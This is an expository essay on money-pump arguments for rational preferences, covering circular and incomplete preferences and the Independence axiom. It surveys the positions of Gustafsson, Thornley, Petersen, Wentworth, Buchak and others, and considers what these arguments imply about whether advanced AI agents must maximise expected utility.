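- If your preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

None of these says that the agent can compare every pair of options, though Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity does need that.

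The third assumption, about ignoring what you have passed up, matters most when testing a real agent. A customer who resolves to refuse all three offers, and does so, keeps her slice and her cent. But at the last offer she has to turn down pineapple, which she prefers, because of her earlier plan. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational, but a customer could still do it, and she would never pay even though her preferences are circular. The tester should therefore also ask her to choose between each pair of toppings separately.

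Arif Ahmed defends a subtler policy called self-regulation, which is to avoid, where possible, any option that might lead to a result you wouldn't have chosen from all the possible results at once. Nobody would choose a mushroom slice and one cent less over the same slice with the cent kept, so the customer refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that this is still a mistake, because she can see that refusing will get her the onion. He also has a money pump that works against people who follow this policy. In pizza terms, the customer starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of each topping. She can pay a cent now to be left alone. If she doesn't, the seller will wait for the draw and then offer her, for two cents, the topping she prefers to the one she has drawn.

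Suppose the difference is always worth more than two cents to her. Then she would accept whatever she drew, so if she refuses to pay now, she will lose two cents for an equal chance of each topping, when paying now would give her the same chances for one cent. She wouldn't have picked either result over the free ticket, so she can't avoid both by following the policy, and she pays the cent.

The customer might also say that paying for her own slice is humiliating, so "mushroom without the cent, when I could have kept it" is worse than onion. If so, she won't pay. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to distinguish outcomes this way. A tester doesn't have to decide whether he is right if she has listed in advance which differences count, including whether humiliation does.

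### If the trader never comes

Richard Pettigrew objects that you may think you are unlikely ever to meet such a trader. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. He claims only that circular preferences would force you into irrationality in a possible situation, not that they usually do any harm.

This is a good reply if the question is whether circular preferences are rational. But to predict what an artificial agent will be like, we need to know how often it would lose anything by having them. A short-sighted agent could lose often. Omohundro's traveller can lose money in any city with taxis, even if the drivers know nothing about her preferences. An agent with foresight generally loses only if somebody arranges the offers around its preferences. Such losses are probably rarer, so a capable planner may be under less pressure to get rid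 of its circular preferences.

### Whether the loss should bother her

Grace asks why the customer should mind losing a cent when she liked each of the three swaps that led to the loss. If the lost cent counts against her preferences, why don't the three improvements count in their favour? Losing money for nothing is bad by the standards of someone with consistent preferences, but the customer's preferences aren't consistent.

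Grace suspects that even a small inconsistency spreads. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2, can keep buying apples for $2 and selling them for $1, losing $1 each time without objecting to any step. This implies that this person is indifferent between being rich and being poor. They could then equally approve of becoming more or less coherent.

I think the customer has better grounds for calling the three swaps a loss than for calling them a gain. She can recognize the loss from just one of her preferences, that she would rather have more money when the pizza is the same. To count the swaps as a gain overall, she has to chain them together, which implies that her mushroom slice is better than itself.

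Grace's question about reform is harder to answer. Suppose the customer stops preferring mushroom to onion. If the only swap anyone ever offers her is to trade her onion pizza for a mushroom one, she will now refuse, and by her old preferences that is a loss. The pump shows that her preferences about pizza can conflict with her wish to keep her money, but it doesn't show which she should change, or that changing is worth it. Gustafsson assumes that paying for what you could have kept is irrational. Grace grants that people seem to become more coherent over time, and would like an explanation that also covers alien AI minds.

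### One decision at a time

Brian Hedden accepts that circular preferences can lead to predictable losses, but denies that this makes them irrational. In his version of the money pump, which he takes from Dougherty, you start with an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie. You prefer apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. Whatever you do, you will be offered three swaps at ten cents each. You can trade your cherry pie for a blueberry, a blueberry for an apple, and an apple for a cherry. By your preferences, each swap improves your collection whether or not you make the others, so you accept them all. You end up with the same three pies and 30 cents less.

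No single decision was a mistake. If anything was irrational, it was the series, and Hedden argues that you can't be irrational for choosing a series of actions. You ought to do something only if you can do it and believe you can. A hiker who could wade across a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can isn't irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden concludes that your options at any moment are only the decisions you can make at that moment. If you can't bind your later self, refusing all three deals isn't something you can bring about now.

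He compares your earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Philosophers don't usually conclude that either prisoner was irrational. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, a young leftist who knows that he will be a rightist by middle age. The young man commits $50,000 to left-wing causes, the older man gives $50,000 to right-wing ones, and the two gifts cancel out. At both ages the nobleman would have preferred making neither gift to making both, so he has wasted $100,000. But changing your politics isn't obviously irrational.

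Gustafsson answers that prisoners have a dilemma only because they want different things. The nobleman's two selves also want different things. But the pizza customer has the same preferences at every offer, and her later selves know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to cooperate, and only the circularity of her preferences stops them. He agrees with Hedden that paying the cent is rational given her preferences, and he blames the preferences for that.

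This explains why the customer's case looks worse than the nobleman's. I don't think it refutes Hedden, because we still can't say which of her decisions was irrational. But Hedden allows that circular preferences might be irrational for some other reason, and Davidson and colleagues suggested one in 1955. If the customer is offered all three toppings at once, she will prefer another topping to whichever one she picks. This problem arises in a single decision, so it doesn't depend on whether a person can be irrational because of a series of decisions. Hedden's argument also doesn't affect the finding that she is incoherent, since she could have decided differently and ended up with the same slice and one more cent.

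### Six ways to pass

The seller has to run his pump twice, changing the order of the toppings, because each order detects circles in only one direction. For example, a customer might prefer mushroom to pineapple, pineapple to onion, and onion to mushroom. If the seller offers onion before pineapple, she will refuse to pay at the first offer and take the onion at the second. He has to offer pineapple before onion to catch her.

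If a customer strictly prefers one topping in each pair and her answers don't form a circle, they fit a consistent order. Three toppings have six possible strict orders, and all six pass the test. If mushroom is her favourite, she refuses every offer. If her favourite is onion or pineapple, she refuses to pay and waits for that slice. In every case she gets her favourite topping and keeps her cent.

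Davidson and colleagues listed the same six patterns for timocracy, oligarchy and democracy, and allowing ties would add seven more. The test doesn't favour any of them. A customer could escape the pump by ranking onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, or by ranking them in the reverse order.

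## Testing for options the agent cannot compare

The pizza customer had a preference between every two toppings, so the seller could always work out her choice. People often have no preference between two options. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) call this ubiquitous in ordinary life and complain that orthodox decision theory offers no guidance in such cases.

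An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A single gap violates Completeness, so the agent can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Anyone who thinks that avoiding needless losses leads an agent to maximise expected utility therefore has to show that gaps cause such losses.

### The bonus test

An agent's choice between two options doesn't show whether it is indifferent between them or can't compare them, because it may pick at random in either case. Elliott Thornley's test in *There are no coherence theorems* is to make one option slightly better and offer the choice again.

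Suppose you can have either of two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, and you don't mind which you get. If someone adds an eleventh bill to one pot, you'll take that pot, so you were indifferent. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference, although you'd take the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. In that case you weren't indifferent between the egg and the album, because you would then value the album the same as the plain egg, and so less than the egg with the dollar.

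If the agent can't answer questions, you can run the test with trades. You first check that it will sometimes swap the egg for the album and sometimes the album for the egg, with nothing added on either side. Then, when it holds the album, you offer it the egg plus a dollar in exchange. An indifferent agent would always accept, so if this one sometimes refuses, it seems to have a gap between the egg and the album.

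Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a gap in an agent's preferences makes a practical difference only if it remains after some small change to the options. If adding even the tiniest bonus to one option always produced a preference, he would treat the agent as indifferent. He also doesn't count a pair of options as a gap just because the agent has never considered it. The agent's preferences are complete if it would reach a ranking whenever it compared two options, just as a calculator can work out any sum you type in without having the answer stored.

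The test can mislead. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two, and she remains indifferent if the first cup is improved to three lumps. She can compare every pair of cups, but her answers match those about the egg and the album because her indifference violates Transitivity.

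A failed bonus test therefore shows that the agent violates Completeness or Transitivity, and you need other evidence to tell which. It helps to ask whether the options differ in kind, like an egg and an album, or lie on one scale where the agent can't detect small differences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They add that the results needn't be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are a problem only if the agent's preferences are complete. The coffee drinker seems to be an example.

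The wording of the question can matter too. Someone with a gap may choose the album if you call it a family record, and the egg if you call it an investment. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls Completeness normatively dubious and argues that rejecting it makes room for such responses to be rational. A tester who sees an answer change with the wording should try the bonus test before concluding that the agent is confused.

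### A pump that might not pump

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it as the Single-Souring Money Pump. You have the egg, and you know that two offers are coming:

1. Swap the egg for the album.
2. If you took the album, swap it for the egg and pay a dollar.

You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you might accept the first offer. A one-dollar difference doesn't give you a preference, so you might accept the second as well. Accepting both is a dominated strategy, because you end up with the egg and one dollar less when you could have kept the egg without losing the dollar.

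Unlike the pizza customer's preferences, yours don't require you to make the trades that lead to a loss. You could refuse the first offer and keep the egg, or accept it and keep the album, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson points out that the scheme is therefore a poor one for the trader, who may end up only exchanging an album for an egg. But you still need some way to avoid accepting both offers by accident.

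### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. If you gave up the egg for the album, you would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. You could still keep the egg in the first place.

He also argues that the policy never makes you act against a preference. Suppose you can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. The policy would cause trouble only if it ruled out B, because you prefer A to B, and left you with C, although you prefer B to C. But then you also prefer A to C, so both later options are worse than A. You could have foreseen this, so you would have taken A at the start. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

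The proof has three assumptions.

- Your strict preferences are transitive.
- You know in advance what trades you will face.
- You can use backward induction.

Thornley thinks a loss needn't reflect badly on your preferences if you lack the knowledge or the foresight. But surprises weaken his guarantee. Suppose you swap the egg for the album, and then someone unexpectedly makes you exchange the album for either the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two dollars. Both are worse than the egg you turned down, so the policy forbids both, and you have to break it. Thornley has since become less confident that advanced artificial agents would know their trades in advance.

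The policy resembles that of a pizza customer who resolves to refuse every offer and keeps her cent. But she has to turn down a pineapple slice she prefers because of her earlier plan. With the egg and the album, you use memory only to settle a choice that your preferences left open.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson thinks he can force an agent with gaps to pay. He relies on a principle of precaution, which rules out any route that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. In Chang's pump, the principle requires you to keep the egg at the start, because accepting the album might lead to the egg minus a dollar and can't lead to anything you prefer to the egg.

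His Precaution Money Pump exploits that caution. Suppose you cannot compare the egg and the album, even when one of them comes with a few dollars more or less. You have the egg, and the trader announces four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album, free.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

You work backwards.

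- At the fourth offer, you have no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so you might do either.
- At the third offer, refusing might leave you with the album minus a dollar, and can't get you anything you prefer to the album. You take the album.
- At the second offer, you have no preference between the egg minus $2 and the album you expect to get by refusing, so you might do either.
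- At the first offer, refusing might leave you with the egg minus $2, and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg minus $1. You pay the dollar.

You could have kept the egg and your dollar by saying no four times. The obvious objection is that you don't need to guard against your own later choices if you can make good ones. Gustafsson returns to Chang's pump to answer this. If you accept both of her offers, either your preferences or at least one of your choices must have been irrational. He argues that the second choice wasn't irrational, because you had no preference between the options that remained, and the egg you'd given up was a sunk cost. So if your preferences were rational, the first choice was irrational. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what you actually do later, accepting the first offer was irrational even if you go on to keep the album.

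This argument fails if rationality requires you to consider what you turned down. Gustafsson acknowledges that a tie-breaking rule would block his argument if you were rationally required to follow it at the second offer. He rejects such a requirement because he thinks only the options you can still reach should matter.

Someone following Thornley's policy can safely face the four offers because she can refuse them all. Having refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2 for it, and having refused the free album, she won't pay for that either. Gustafsson would call her irrational for letting her past choices affect later ones, but they do so only where she has no preference, so it's hard to see what she has done wrong by her own standards. Thornley adds that for predicting what a machine will do, the only question is whether a machine could make a plan and stick to it, which it plainly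 could.

### What the theorems prove

Thornley claims that no theorem proves an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. He supported this claim by checking the results that writers on AI safety usually cite.

| Result | What it proves | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
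| Savage's theorem | Preferences satisfying a different set of axioms yield both probabilities and utilities | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | A similar representation holds in another framework | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Bettors face a guaranteed loss if their beliefs break the laws of probability, or if they update them by a non-standard rule | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
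| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claims to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro leaves out Completeness, and so treats the absence of preference cycles as if it were Transitivity. An agent can have no cycle among the egg, the album and the egg plus a dollar, and still not rank all three. Omohundro also leaves out Continuity.

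Rohin Shah regards the mistake as harmless. He and Thornley agree that the complete class theorem would support the usual claim if people who cite it added "if the agent has complete and transitive preferences". Thornley replies that these two properties are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Thornley's position is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to predict what an unfamiliar agent will be like. Wentworth disputes some of Thornley's arguments but accepts the related point that the classic theorems assume properties that a powerful agent doesn't obviously have.

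Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. For circular preferences, he uses the standard money pump. If you can't compare two goods, he'll swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a money pump, and he doesn't expect you to object, since you have no preference either way. He says that combining this with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem.

Thornley answered that you can refuse the swap because you have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and his policy specifies when to refuse. Yudkowsky's argument works against an agent that agrees to any trade it doesn't dislike, but it doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must agree to all such trades.

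He also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the complete class theorem doesn't apply because the rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of something that powerfully steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and can't be viewed as a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser. The request is reasonable, but the lack of an example doesn't prove that none can exist.

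### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a trade only if at least one member gains and none loses.

Suppose a committee has two members. One values the album at $100 more than the egg, and the other does the reverse. They disagree about whether to swap the album for the egg plus $1, so the committee has a gap. If the bonus is $150 instead of $1, they both want the egg. The members' disagreement explains why a small bonus doesn't settle the choice and a large one does.

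A committee that votes on each trade separately will never trade its way from the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it can miss out on gains. Suppose it has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. The second member would veto giving up the egg for the album, and the first would veto giving up the album for the egg plus a dollar. The committee keeps the egg, although both members would rather have the egg and the dollar.

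In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to make a deal in advance, and that such deals tend to fill in the missing preferences. For example, suppose a coin toss decides what the committee gets. If the coin lands heads, the committee gets the album and an offer to exchange it for the egg plus a dollar. If tails, the committee gets the egg and an offer to exchange it for the album plus a dollar.

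| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Album | Egg |
| Accept both offers | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |

Whichever way the coin lands, one member will then object to the swap. But before the toss, both members should want to accept both offers, because either plan gives an even chance of the egg or the album, and accepting both adds a dollar. So they would both agree to bind the committee to accepting both.

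No single utility function recommends refusing both offers, so the agent should avoid that plan. Refusing on heads requires the album to be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and refusing on tails requires the egg to be worth at least as much as the album plus a dollar, which cannot both be true. The agent could instead follow one of its utility functions by refusing one offer and accepting the other, or accept both as a compromise between them.

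### Whether refusing is a mistake

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that refuses both offers has made a mistake in cases like this, which they call Opaque Sweetening. Once the agent knows how the coin landed, it doesn't prefer what it could have had to what it got. Refusing both offers also isn't dominated state by state, because the agent doesn't consider the egg plus a dollar at least as good as the album.

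*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that you should accept anyway, on the principle that you must prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. Here, accepting gives you the same chances of an egg and an album, each with a dollar added. The rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits refusing because you never prefer the outcome you would have got by accepting.

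The dispute affects Thornley's proof, which assumes transitive preferences. Suppose a third plan gives you the egg on heads and the album on tails, with no dollar. Accepting both offers beats this plan by a dollar however the coin lands. The third plan gives you the same chances of getting each item as refusing both offers, so you would presumably be indifferent between them. Transitivity then requires you to prefer accepting to refusing. But you can't have that preference if you may never disprefer an option that never does worse.

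*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory that combines incomplete preferences with this last rule, the Never Worse Principle, violates Transitivity. It also treats the money pump for Transitivity as more serious than the one for Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape the conflict by giving up the Never Worse Principle and accepting both offers. It then has to compare whole plans before the coin lands, and a policy about options it has already turned down doesn't require that.

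### Choosing among whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023), written partly to answer Wentworth and Lorell, gives a rule for comparing plans called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule sets aside any available plan that is worse than another and picks freely among the rest. As it acts, it also avoids any plan that was worse than another available earlier.

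Petersen requires an agent to be unexploitable, meaning that its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it. His rule achieves both without making the agent choose against its preferences. It works for agents that re-evaluate their plans as they go, use backward induction, or make a plan and stick to it. He proves this for known outcomes and, under stated conditions, for uncertain ones.

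He doesn't need Transitivity either. It is enough that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, even if the other links are indifference. The pizza customer fails this condition, but someone with a gap between the egg and the album can meet it.

With the coin toss, the rule excludes refusing both offers, because accepting both is a dollar better under every utility function on the committee. The rule allows accepting both, always choosing the egg, or always choosing the album. But the agent's choices on heads and tails must belong to the same allowed plan. Keeping the album on heads is part of always choosing the album, and keeping the egg on tails is part of always choosing the egg, but doing both means refusing both offers, which the rule excludes.

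Petersen's result seems to settle the narrow question of whether preferential gaps must lead to losses. An agent can have such gaps, know about them, and still avoid every dominated plan. Wentworth objects that such an agent may be hard to distinguish from one with complete preferences.

### Picking a utility function and keeping to it

Readers of Thornley's essay noticed that his policy resembles picking a utility function at random and acting on it. If you turn down the egg plus $20 to keep the album, you'll never later accept the egg plus $10. You behave as if the album were worth at least $20 more than the egg. Each choice can narrow the range of prices you're willing to act on.

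The resemblance isn't exact. Suppose you have the album, and no bonus below $100 would settle your choice between it and the egg. You swap the album for the egg plus $30, then swap back. Later you swap the album for the egg plus $40, then swap back. The policy allows all four trades, and you end up with the album, having lost nothing. But no utility function fits all four, because the first trade implies that the egg plus $30 is worth at least as much as the album, and the last implies that the album is worth at least as much as the egg plus $40.

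Wentworth makes a similar objection to Petersen. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences consistent with that plan, so the gaps in its preferences disappear sooner than expected.

Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent may choose, what it must choose, and what it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it arbitrarily picks the hay and sets off. You can now predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. If you put it back between the two, it might go to the water.

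This is the better answer to the question of representation. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, an agent has a utility function if its preferences match that function across all the available lotteries, and one walk towards the hay doesn't show that. But if you can watch the mule only once, you may never be able to tell whether its preferences match. Wentworth also has a practical reason to care about what the agent does after it has chosen, because a gap that has no effect after that may be useless to whoever built it in.

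Petersen gives another limit on how far the gaps can close when the agent discovers options it hadn't known about. Suppose the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it. The agent will then always have at least as many options to choose among arbitrarily as there are groups. The egg and the album don't satisfy this condition, because the egg plus a million dollars is comparable to both the plain egg and the album, which aren't comparable to each other. So the guarantee doesn't cover gaps that a large enough bonus can close.

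### Many utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann showed in *Utility theory without the completeness axiom* (1962) that much of expected utility theory still holds without Completeness. Under his conditions, there is a utility function such that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has higher expected utility. But one lottery can have higher expected utility than another without the agent preferring it. For example, a function that assigns the album the same utility as the egg plus $30 is consistent with the committee's preferences. It also assigns the egg plus $31 higher utility than the album, although the committee doesn't prefer the egg plus $31 to the album.

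You can recover the gaps by using several functions at once. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a set of utility functions U such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

The agent prefers one lottery to another when every function in U gives it at least as high an expected utility and at least one gives it a higher expected utility. If some functions give the first lottery a higher expected utility and others give the second a higher one, the agent has a gap between them. When U contains only one function, this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

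If the probabilities also have to come from the agent's preferences, dropping Completeness gives a more complicated result. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops it from a standard set of axioms and gets a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. These utilities can depend on the state of the world, as when an umbrella is worth more to you in the rain. Nau needs a stronger axiom to separate every member into probabilities and utilities.

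A coherent agent therefore doesn't need a single utility function that matches all its preferences. It can have a set of utility functions, prefer one option to another only when they all agree, and choose carefully when they disagree. Thornley hopes to use this freedom to train artificial agents that have no preference about when people shut them down and so won't give anything up to change the timing.

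An agent that passes up no sure gains and accepts no sure losses could still have no preference between an egg and an album, even when a dollar is added to one of them. You could still expect capable agents to have complete preferences, perhaps because an agent that follows one utility function is simpler to build than one that keeps track of several. That may be true, but it is a claim about how agents come into existence.

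## Testing choices that involve risk

Cycles and gaps in preferences can appear even when every option is certain. The other two axioms of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, Independence and Continuity, concern chances, so testing them requires lotteries. Independence is the axiom people are best known for violating. It requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss might replace whichever you choose with the same third option.

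### A million for certain

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that challenge Independence. Yudkowsky adapts them in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In these choices, you get nothing if you don't win.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

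Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. In Yudkowsky's account, different people answer the two questions, so anyone testing a particular agent has to ask it both questions.

Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $5 million has a utility of 1, and $1 million has a utility of u. Someone who takes a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million must have u above 0.9. Someone who takes a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million must have 0.5u below 0.45, which puts u below 0.9. No utility function fits both choices. The conflict doesn't depend on judging gambles by their average winnings, since a utility function can value the fifth million less than the first.

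The second choice is the first preceded by a coin toss, where heads gives you nothing and tails gives you the first choice. Independence therefore requires you to pick the same letter both times, but allows either. Choosing A twice fits any u between 0.9 and 1, and choosing B twice fits any u between 0 and 0.9. Yudkowsky suggests asking yourself whether another $4 million would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first million.

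Two people can both choose B for very different reasons. If every dollar matters equally to one of them, that person's u is 0.2. If the extra $4 million would add less than a fifth of what the first million did for the other, that person's u might be 0.85. More questions would tell them apart, but only by revealing more about what each wants. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, makes the same point about a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If every life counts equally, the gamble has ten times the expected utility. But expected utility theory only requires consistency, so you have to decide for yourself whether a gamble is worth it.

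### Paying two cents to move a switch

Yudkowsky turns the common answers into a money pump. Suppose a switch points to A, and in a minute he will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing, and if it lands tails, you get the option from the first choice that the switch points to.

1. Before the toss, you effectively face the second choice, where you prefer B. You pay a cent to move the switch to B.
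2. The coin lands tails. You now face the first choice, where you prefer A. You pay another cent to move the switch back.

You have paid two cents, and the switch is back where it started. If the coin had landed heads, you would have paid one cent for nothing. Leaving the switch alone would have been better either way, so you followed a dominated strategy.

### Choosing afresh, looking ahead and keeping to a plan

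You lost the two cents because you treated each offer as if it were the last. Starting with a plan to leave the switch at B wouldn't have helped if you dropped the plan as soon as you preferred something else.

Suppose instead you foresee that if you move the switch to B, you'll pay to move it back after tails. So you leave it at A and keep your money, but you give up B, which you preferred before the toss.

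A different offer can still cost you money. Suppose the switch starts at B, and you can move it for free after the toss. Before the toss, the seller offers to weld it in place for a cent. You know that without the weld you'll move it to A on tails, and you currently prefer B by more than a cent, so you pay. You could have had B for free by never touching the switch. This is a version of a money pump in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020).

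You can avoid both losses by choosing the plan you like best at the start and keeping to it. Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 and called it resolute choice.

| How you choose | Switch starts at A, each move costs a cent | Switch starts at B, welding costs a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Afresh at each step | Pay two cents and end with A | Refuse the weld, then move to A on tails |
| By foreseeing later choices | Refuse to pay and keep A | Pay a cent for the weld |
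| By keeping to a plan | Pay one cent for B and leave it there | Refuse the weld and leave the switch at B |

The resolute agent's one cent in the first case isn't wasted, because she had no cheaper way to get B. But after tails she has to turn down a guaranteed million that she would take on any other day. Being resolute therefore requires more of her than Thornley's policy requires of someone choosing between the egg and the album, because she has to act against a preference.

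Surprise offers are also a problem. If the agent learns of the second offer only after the toss, she has no plan that covers it. To avoid the two-cent pump, she must work out what she would have planned had she known about it beforehand, and follow that plan.

### Buchak's weighting of risk

The main theory on which the common answers can be rational is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It adds a function r that determines how much weight you give to a chance of doing better. For a lottery with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the value is

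u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent weights the chance of doing better by less than its probability. Suppose r(p) is the average of p and p², and the utility of $1 million is 0.86.

- In the first choice, A is worth 0.86. The 90% chance in B has a weight of 0.855, so B is worth 0.855, and you take A.
- In the second choice, the 50% chance in A has a weight of 0.375, so A is worth about 0.323. The 45% chance in B has a weight of about 0.326, so B is worth 0.326, and you take B.

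Not every cautious r allows this. If r(p) = p², halving the chances cuts both weights to a quarter of their size, so you give the same answer both times. Different agents can have different r, just as they can have different utilities.

Earlier theories of this type, such as cumulative prospect theory, were mainly meant to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak argues that choosing this way is rational. According to Gustafsson, Buchak also accepts that you should prefer one lottery to another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some. An agent following her theory therefore never picks a lottery that is worse in this sense than another on offer. Any loss from its attitude to risk has to come from a series of choices.

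### The same chances for a dollar less

Gustafsson (2020) tries to show that such a loss is unavoidable. He uses numbers closer to Allais's own, where the options share an 89% chance of the same result.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. The welding offer doesn't work against these preferences alone, because they don't determine whether you prefer $1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson therefore combines the two choices.

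Suppose your preferences are strong enough to survive a one-dollar fee. A fair coin decides which choice you get. On heads, you can have L1 for a dollar or L2 for free. On tails, you can have L4 for a dollar or L3 for free. You would pay the dollar both times. Before the toss, your two possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $0 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
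| L1 on heads, L4 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
| L2 on heads, L3 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | None |

The chances are identical, so you pay a dollar for nothing. A cautious person has no reason to pay it, because doing so doesn't make any bad result less likely.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adds an offer at the beginning to exploit an agent that looks ahead. You already own the free plan, and the seller will offer you the one-dollar swaps after the toss. He offers to go away now for 50 cents. You know you would accept either swap, which would leave you with the same chances and a dollar less, so you pay the 50 cents. You could have had the same prize and kept your money, however the coin and the lotteries turn out.

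Gustafsson assumes a rule that, at every point you could reach, you won't follow a plan if you prefer the prospect of another plan open to you. Before the toss, the rule excludes paying both fees, but after the toss it excludes refusing either one. Nobody with these preferences can obey the rule throughout, so he concludes that the preferences are irrational. Anyone who keeps to a plan will deny that the rule applies after the toss, so the argument doesn't refute Buchak if she can defend keeping to plans.

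It also doesn't establish Independence in the form that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs. Gustafsson proves this with a theory he admits is implausible. In this theory, outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. The agent prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if each option is changed to include an even chance of a cancelling outcome instead, both have a value of zero and the agent is indifferent. Such an agent can compare all lotteries, satisfies Transitivity and Continuity, and never reverses a preference as Allais's subjects do, but no expected-utility function fits its preferences.

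Gustafsson rules this agent out by adding Completeness, Transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. In 2020 he thought that arguments of this kind couldn't establish Completeness. He later devised the Precaution Money Pump to argue for it, but an agent that remembers what it turned down can avoid that pump. The doubts about Completeness therefore also apply to the case for full Independence.

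### Doing without Independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay from March 2026, argues that decision theorists should drop the axiom, much as geometers learned to do without Euclid's parallel postulate. It starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that your preferences must satisfy Independence if you always carry out your plans and, at each point, choose only by what is still possible. But you can give up the second condition and keep the first. The essay concludes that Independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation.

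The essay originally claimed that agents who foresee their later choices are also safe. Thornley objected in the comments that such agents can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as the welding offer shows, and the essay now includes a note accepting this.

He also thought it hadn't dealt with Gustafsson's objection to keeping to a plan. If you still prefer the certain million after tails, you act against your own preference by turning it down. If you no longer prefer it, your preferences have changed, and the plan is no defence of the ones you started with. The reply in the comments was that a resolute agent's preferences are about the whole course of events, and these never change. This is consistent, but it means that two agents with the same tastes, facing the same options, may have to choose differently because of a past coin toss.

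Some decision theorists welcome that consequence. The essay quotes Scott Garrabrant, who argued in 2022 that every argument for utility he knows of assumes you stop caring about possible worlds once you learn you aren't in them. If a coin lands tails and you still care about what would have happened on heads, what you planned for heads can matter to your choice.

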